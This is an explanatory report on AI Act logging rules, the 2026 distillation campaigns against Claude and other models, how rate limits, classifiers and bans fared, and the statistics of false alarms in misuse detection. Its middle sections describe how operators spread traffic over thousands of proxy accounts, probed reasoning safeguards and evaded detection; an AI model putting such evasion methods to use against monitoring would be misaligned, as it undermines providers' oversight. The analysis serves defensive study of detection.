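The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety part of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, or if it is meant for a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants or identifying people by their faces.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
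|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever develops the system or sells it under their name | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The same | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | An organisation that uses the system in its work | Keep the logs for at least six months |

Article 12 sets few requirements for what the logs must contain. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes, follow the system after its sale and monitor how it operates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require logs to include the prompt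 or the seed, or to be protected against tampering.

Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can set a different period. Someone who discovers a harmful decision after seven months may therefore find that the log has been deleted.

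These duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

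#### Does a general-purpose service have to keep logs?

Whether Article 12 covers a general-purpose image or text service depends on the purpose for which its provider offers it, not on whether someone could misuse it. An image editor sold for illustration would probably fall outside the article, even if someone used it to fake an image of a bribe.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a chatbot sold as useful for almost anything as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a clause in the terms of service against ranking job applicants would not be enough if the provider's advertising promoted that use. The draft's election rules leave out general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing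 elections, according to EPD's commentary *Intentionality Unlocked*.

The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind the courts, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that regulators will use them as a benchmark. If the final version keeps this wording, many chatbot companies will have to either narrow what they advertise or meet the high-risk rules.

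The duties can also apply to a customer. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm may take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, including those for logging.

The July amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain the data and documents it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. With some exceptions, the Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. Such an order could apply to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't high-risk, but it doesn't create a permanent duty to log every prompt.

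### Standards for AI logging

Companies have little settled guidance on how to meet Article 12. Two standards are in preparation: the international ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and the European EN 18229-1, which refers to the international standard and is meant to connect it to the Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comment.

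A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By late October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

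VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft requires logging during normal operation, during automated monitoring and when a person intervenes. Entries include times, components and, where privacy permits, user identities. They also include details of errors, such as their severity, whether the system tried again and whether it told the user. The draft prescribes no fixed format, so two compliant companies could keep logs that an investigator can't easily compare. VDE's summary of the storage rules mentions secure backups and control over who can read, write or delete logs, but not hash chains.

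A detailed technical log may still omit how people contributed to a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For a high-risk system, the log may need to show whether a reviewer examined a warning or clicked past it.

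## How the defences fared against the distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In 2026, American companies and security agencies described large distillation campaigns against commercial models. Their accounts give some idea of how rate limits, anomaly detection and logs perform outside simulations, but nearly all the detailed figures come from Anthropic.

### The campaigns in order

Suspicions of illicit distillation predate the 2026 reports. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, were taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface.

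In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google's threat researchers documented attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities and observed that distillation attacks had increased over the preceding year.

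ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes an April White House memo that describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the three from February. It gives totals for five of them:

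| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. DeepSeek's exchanges in two weeks of July alone were about 80 times its February figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic had spent the months in between building tools to find such campaigns.

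Not every exchange became training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own software for developing models, and Zhipu used Claude to grade other models' answers.

### How much each account sent

For four of the campaigns, Anthropic gives enough detail to estimate the average daily load per account:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
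| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, preparing training data | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Just under 6 |

Alibaba's 860 exchanges a day average one every 100 seconds, day and night. No person works like that, but the rate is far below an ordinary request limit. The lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day. If similar limits applied to the older Opus models that Alibaba used, one account could have sent the whole day's traffic without exceeding its request limit.

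Caps on tokens and spending would have stopped that account much sooner. If each exchange cost ten cents, even an account sending only 860 a day would have reached a $500 monthly spending cap in about six days. Spending caps therefore probably did more than request limits to make Alibaba use thousands of accounts, though Alibaba may also have wanted to avoid attention or survive bans.

A daily cap low enough to hinder distillation would also have affected many honest customers. With a cap of 500 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts at its peak, which is not many more than it had, since one of its two main pools contained nearly 5,000. A cap of 100 would have raised the number to 30,000, but a programmer's coding assistant can easily send more than 100 requests in a working day.

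A provider could still use request volume as a clue. An account that sends 860 requests a day with no quiet hours deserves a closer look, especially if it is new. But many businesses run software around the clock, so volume works better when combined with other clues.

A per-account limit had little chance of catching the Moonshot relay, in which Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. The accounts averaged about six requests a day each, which is light use even for one person. Some accounts may have been busier, but if a tenth of them had carried all the traffic, each would still have sent only about 56 requests a day. The content of the requests may also have looked ordinary, since it came from real customers.

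The relay's 5,380 accounts were conspicuous only as a group. If Anthropic had known from the start that they all served one operator, it would have seen a single customer sending 30,000 requests a day. The relay was a small part of Moonshot's activity, which averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day between May and July. Anthropic does not give the number of accounts behind the rest, so the figure of six requests a day per account applies only to the relay.

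A company can copy a model's answers without an account of its own for the provider to limit. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those people had reached Claude through apps or resellers that kept the conversations and sold them. A provider that discovered the sales could act against the reseller, but no check on the requests would reveal that the answers were later sold.

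### What gave the campaigns away

The content of the prompts was one clue. In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned findings. Anyone might send such a prompt, but Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Suppose 500 accounts sent 50,000 such prompts, or 100 each. One account's prompts would look much like those of a shop requesting product descriptions from a template. The repetition across all the accounts would be much harder to explain, although a popular app might produce a similar pattern.

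Timing and payment data were more useful against DeepSeek, whose exchanges made up only about 1% of the February total. Its accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Anthropic interpreted this as an attempt to spread the load, increase throughput and avoid detection. The coordination seems to have made this fairly small campaign easier to recognise.

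According to Anthropic, Moonshot was harder to detect as a single operation because it used different types of account and several routes to the model. This variety seems to have hidden the coordination even though Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each over the campaign.

Repeated failures can also reveal that someone is preparing a campaign. One company, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past the protections on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic rejected the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign using what had worked. A limit on refused attempts could interrupt such tests if the provider can link the requests.

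Anthropic has also built classifiers to recognise distillation, and says it strengthened them when it released Fable 5. Neither its February nor its September report includes their true-positive or false-positive rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they work better than the detectors that Liu and colleagues or Khilar tested.

#### A campaign caught while it was running

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch the campaign from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Such a fast, coordinated switch may be a useful sign of distillation, since businesses often test a new model before moving their work to it. It would be weak evidence on its own, because enthusiastic customers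 also switch quickly.

Early detection did not prevent MiniMax's copying. Its campaign was the largest of the three in the February report, with 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic does not say how many took place after it detected the campaign. A provider that keeps watching learns more about the operator, while the operator keeps collecting answers. In the September report, Anthropic says it believes MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company to collect other people's exchanges with American models.

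### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic used detection to find accounts that belonged together. Its investigators could identify who was behind them only with records of where the requests came from and how the accounts were set up. They compared network addresses, looked for shared infrastructure and examined request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request.

Anthropic says this metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, investigators also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

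These are different kinds of evidence, and an innocent explanation becomes less likely when several agree. Anthropic says it attributed every campaign with high confidence, but it has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation. Even a tamper-evident log could not confirm that interpretation.

Shared accounts make attribution less certain. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, it described a proxy network (a service that resells access through accounts it controls) that had more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Counting everything from a shared account as distillation by one company would overstate that company's total. Anthropic does not explain how it divided this traffic.

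Proxy services also use keys stolen from legitimate companies, so the account in the log may belong to a victim. If the provider blocks a stolen key, the thief can no longer use it, but the victim's software may also stop working.

### What happened after the bans

When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The ban must have caused some disruption, but Anthropic does not say how much traffic fell or for how long. Resellers replaced banned accounts in the February campaigns too.

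Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning them one by one. This makes it harder for an operator to continue with the remaining accounts, but the campaign may continue during the investigation. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day between May and July, so a week's delay at that pace would give it more than 11 million additional answers.

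Identity checks could make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. The company has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators had often exploited. Honest students and founders also have to pass these checks. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described this as a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use, and judged that the companies' efforts against misuse had met with mixed success.

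Stronger protection on one model can also send an operator to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable 5. After Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results, it switched to a leading model from another American company and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees chose these two models specifically because they considered the safeguards weaker. The protection of Fable 5 is one of the clearest successes in the September report, but it moved much of the distillation to a competitor's model.

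Anthropic also changed Claude to show a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full reasoning. This reduces what an attacker gains from each request, as did the changes OpenAI and Google made after Carlini and colleagues copied part of their models. It may therefore help even when the provider has failed to recognise the attacker's account.

### What the American agencies recommended

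The FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, published advice for AI companies in joint advisory AA26-251A. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) dates the advisory to 8 September 2026.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's September report covers all of these companies except StepFun.

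None of the three immediate actions the agencies recommend is a stricter rate limit. They want companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and in particular to monitor how heavily subscribers use what they pay for, whether new accounts go straight to maximum use, and whether a single account sends as much as a large business. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including round-the-clock use without idle periods and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

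Most of these signs depend on how much an account sends or when. They might pick out Alibaba's accounts, which sent 860 exchanges a day, but probably not accounts like Moonshot's, which sent six a day. The advisory's list also includes coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts, which fits the relay better but is harder to measure.

The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. According to Help Net Security, a provider might limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style or switch the user to a weaker model without telling them. An operator who doesn't know the provider has recognised an account has less reason to replace it. But the agencies say the companies already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. Unlike a refusal, altered answers would also leave a customer flagged by mistake unaware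 that there was anything to complain about.

The remaining recommendation is that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators (services that give access to many companies' models) share intelligence. The agencies say the campaigns deliberately spread their work over several providers and switch routes automatically when a provider blocks them. A network address or payment method that appears once at each of five companies may look harmless to each of them. Sharing could reveal the connection, and could have warned the other American company that Zhipu was looking for a less protected model. Anthropic said in February that it was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

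### How reliable the figures are

The accusers have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has long supported American limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and it used the campaigns to argue for those limits in its February report. The agencies belong to a government that is competing with China over AI. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a response from any of the accused companies, and no independent auditor has published a check of the counts.

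Fox News reported after the February disclosure that Anthropic had no evidence that the Chinese government directly coordinated the campaigns. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Both statements could be true, since a government can know about a campaign without directing it.

The dates in the advisory's account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its own R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the American models it lists include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 cannot have contributed to the original R1.

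The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot could have run it on its own computers, in which case no American provider would have received any requests to limit or log.

The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and cite the campaigns' scale and sophistication as evidence. Scale alone doesn't show how much the companies' models depend on copied answers. By February, Anthropic had found only about 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, which seems few for the core of a company's strategy. DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers, or more from Anthropic undetected. A small collection can also be valuable. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns in its September report collected.

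The two accounts of Moonshot are also hard to reconcile. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus models. It also mentions one distillation case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, but does not clearly identify the case. If the agencies are right, Fable's safeguards worked less well against Moonshot than against Zhipu.

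None of these reports can give a true-positive rate, because nobody can count the campaigns that went undetected. If Anthropic found 190 million exchanges out of 200 million, its defences detected nearly all of the copying, although often too late to prevent it. If the total was two billion, they detected less than a tenth. The public figures are consistent with either total, and the missing exchanges would probably include many like those sent through Moonshot's relay, where each account did very little.

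## False alarms: why rare misuse is hard to flag, and who is flagged by mistake

To catch accounts as quiet as those in Moonshot's relay, a provider has to make its detectors more sensitive, and they will then flag more honest customers. How likely an alarm is to be correct depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious. When misuse is rare, even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms.

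### What share of alarms are correct

Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of *N* requests, *bN* are malicious, and the detector flags *tbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and the detector flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms cancels *N* and gives a form of Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are correct = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

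Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious.

| Detector | Correct alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 100 | About 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% true positives, 0.001% false positives | 90 | About 100 | 47% |

Catching every malicious request barely improves the share of correct alarms, but cutting the false-positive rate to a hundredth raises it to nearly half.

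Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits such software. The later journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, warns that the required rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

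A detector can look accurate in tests that contain far more misuse than live traffic does. If it catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, 82% of its alarms will be correct in a test where one request in ten is malicious. In the live traffic described above, the same detector would raise about 200,000 false alarms a day, and only 0.04% of its alarms would be correct.

A very low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.001%, the provider would have to run the detector on about 300,000 requests known to be harmless and get no false alarms. The base rate of misuse is even harder to measure, because it includes misuse that nobody noticed. But the provider can estimate what share of alarms are correct without knowing the base rate, by having people check a random sample of them.

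### Requests, accounts and windows

Published false-positive rates have different denominators, such as requests, accounts or traffic windows, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

Even a low false-alarm rate per request, *f*, adds up for a heavy user. If mistakes are independent and *f* is 0.1%, someone who sends 10 requests a month has a 1% chance of at least one false flag that month. A programmer whose coding assistant sends 100 requests a day has a 95% chance over the same period. If *f* is 0.001%, the programmer's chance is still 3%.

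Using more detectors can also produce more false alarms. Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each for a different kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Ten classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of requests would together wrongly flag up to 1%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

A low false-alarm rate per window can be misleading because each window contains many requests. The MMD detector that Liu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 0.3% of windows of 1,500 requests. In traffic of 10 million requests a day, that would be about 20 false alarms, far fewer than 10,000. But those 20 windows contain 30,000 requests, and the provider would have to work out which of the accounts behind them, if any, had done something wrong.

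The figures for heavy users also assume that mistakes are random, but they probably depend on the subject of the request. Suppose a million accounts send ten requests a day each, and the detector raises 10,000 false alarms a day, or 0.1% of requests. If the mistakes are random, about 26% of accounts get at least one false flag in a month. If they all fall on 10,000 people who write about poisons, malware or murder, only 1% of accounts are affected, but each of those people gets a false flag about once a day.

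Other innocent users flagged by mistake include people who write in a language that the scoring model handles poorly and evaluators whom a detector mistakes for distillers. A mistake about one person may also affect colleagues. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a website for developers, claims that a whole company can lose access to Claude at once, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

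### Reviewing cases in stages

Providers can reduce false alarms by passing flagged cases through several checks, each slower and more expensive than the last. Suppose that every stage passes on 95% of the malicious cases that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones:

| After this stage | Malicious cases left | Harmless cases left |
|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Cheap classifier | 95 | About 100,000 |
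| Larger model | 90 | About 1,000 |
| Human reviewer | 86 | About 10 |

About 90% of the remaining cases are malicious. At five minutes a case, reviewing them takes 91 hours a day, which is work for eleven or twelve people. Without the larger model, reviewers would receive 100,000 cases a day, and the provider would need more than a thousand reviewers.

The last figure in the table is the product of three error rates of 1%, which assumes that the stages make mistakes independently. They probably don't, because a classifier has already flagged the 100,000 harmless requests that reach the larger model, and both may well flag a toxicologist's question about lethal doses.

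Suppose instead that the larger model wrongly passes on 20% of the harmless cases it receives, and the reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of theirs. The reviewers then receive 20,000 harmless cases a day and confirm 2,000 of them, so only 4% of the confirmed cases are malicious. The larger model could still have a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary traffic. A provider therefore has to measure each stage's error rate on the cases that reach it.

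Screening stages help most when they use different evidence, as Anthropic's probe and classifiers do. Human reviewers may add less than they seem to if they see the earlier scores and tend to agree with them. They also never see malicious requests that the low-compute classifier fails to flag.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence for threats of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained reviewers read it in context and can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate it. A smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The post gives no error rate for any stage.

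### Matching the response to the certainty

If a provider acts on every alarm, most of the people it punishes will be innocent, but if it ignores most alarms, it gets little use from its detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for computer networks and analyses policies that involve waiting before responding to a signal.

Waiting for more requests can help because each one adds evidence. In the example of 10 million requests, the odds that an alarm from the first detector is correct are 90 to 10,000. Suppose that a malicious user's next request would also be malicious. If the account's next request sets off an alarm too, the odds improve by a factor of 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and the chance that the account is malicious rises from 0.9% to 89%. This again assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they would not be for the toxicologist,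 so a second flag on that account would add very little.

The provider can also respond mildly at first and more severely as it becomes more certain:

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | What a guilty user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log the request | Someone may later read private text | Everything |
| Slow the account down | Lost time, perhaps a missed deadline | Continue at a lower pace |
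| Ask for verification | Some effort, or exclusion for someone without the right documents | Continue with a borrowed or bought identity |
| Refuse the request | A missing answer, perhaps to a nurse who needs it quickly | Reword it or use another model |
| Suspend the account | Loss of a paid tool, and of income if a business relies on it | Open another account |
| Report to the police | A frightening visit, a search or detention | Depends on what the police do |

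How certain the provider should be depends on the harm of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the user is guilty, *A* the harm of acting against an innocent user and *M* the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting causes an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*A* and not acting causes *pM*, so acting does less harm when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If wrongly suspending an account does a quarter as much harm as leaving a malicious account open, the provider should suspend an account when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 20%. An alarm that is correct 0.9% of the time is far below that threshold and might justify only a log entry or a further check.

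Reports to the police don't clearly belong at the strict end of this scale, because both mistakes can be terrible. If a missed attack did 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary police visit, the formula would justify a report at a probability of 0.01%. At that probability, police would visit about 10,000 innocent people for each attacker. The formula overstates the case for reporting unless *M* includes only harm that a report would prevent. It should also include less visible harms of reporting, such as police time taken from other work, or people becoming afraid to describe violent thoughts.

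OpenAI's 24-hour suspension for attempts to find child sexual abuse material is an example of a graded response. The suspension comes with a warning that directs the user to specialised help, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

### What bans and appeals reveal

Successful appeals are the clearest public evidence of wrongful suspensions. In the table below, the figures for the latest half-year come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July. The 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025), and the early 2025 figures come from a later edition of the same series. In January, Anthropic published the number of bans for late 2025. The appeal figures for that period are the company's, as reproduced on No AI Lockout's campaign page, *Public Data. Public Sources*.

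| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have started banning on weaker evidence or become more willing to admit mistakes. The mix of cases may also have changed, since the total includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and other breaches of the terms. The published totals don't show which of these explanations are right.

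The 42,000 reversals are 0.37% of the bans in that half-year, but the true share of wrongful bans could be much higher, because about 96% of banned users didn't appeal. If their bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. That estimate is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and an operator with thousands of disposable accounts can open more instead. But some innocent people also don't appeal, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some of the appeals it received.

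None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless accounts. They are also hard to compare with other companies' figures. According to the European Commission, online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, but many of those decisions concerned single posts rather than whole accounts. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions and may count several actions for one piece of content.

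An appeal takes time even when it succeeds. In *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic promises to reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Individual users it bans under its usage policy can still log in to export their data, which reduces the damage but doesn't restore a tool they need for work.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

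O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and human reviewers examined it. According to the letter, OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", which it required before telling the police. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

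OpenAI defended a high threshold by citing the harm false alarms can do. It argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI also mentioned privacy.

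The detector and the first human review had therefore both worked. The disputed decision came at the last step, the choice between a suspension and a police report. The suspension failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. O'Leary disclosed that the user had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the user's name became public.

Who made the decision, and on what evidence, is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026), the province alleges that the reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that the company's leadership declined. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026) writes in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. Nobody has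 yet proved how specific the conversations were or that a report would have prevented the attack.

The police had already been in contact with the attacker over her mental health, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). A report from OpenAI might have given them the decisive information, or it might have led to another contact of the same kind.

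Hindsight also makes the choice look easier than it was. O'Leary's letter doesn't say how many similar accounts OpenAI closed without telling the police. If one such user in 1,000 went on to attack somebody, then with a lower threshold for reporting, police would have contacted 999 others for each attacker. Many people might accept that if officers only telephoned, but object if they arrived armed.

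#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the shooting. In the letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the account if it found the account today, because its criteria no longer require a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She said the company made these changes "several months ago", and Global News reported that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the exact date.

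The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds. Solomon replied that he had not seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In March he asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police.

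In October, OpenAI announced limits for ChatGPT, deliberately accepting more false alarms for teenagers. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will withhold some practical information about weapons from them even when they give no sign of violent intent.

### When a provider does call the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters, so outsiders can't estimate how many were mistaken. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those figures.

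Providers report far more people over child sexual abuse material than over violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matches with known illegal images and 2,018 from a classifier. An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, but when a provider refers someone over violence, it is usually asking the police to act on a prediction.

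Such a prediction can have serious consequences for the person flagged, as one of the cases OpenAI cited in support of its referrals shows. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in detention and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

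The report has not been proven wrongful, and the referral may have protected a child. But if the lawyer is right about the missing replies, investigators had to judge the user's messages without the chatbot's side of the conversation. A message that reads like a plan may have been an answer to the chatbot's question, or part of a story the user was writing with it.

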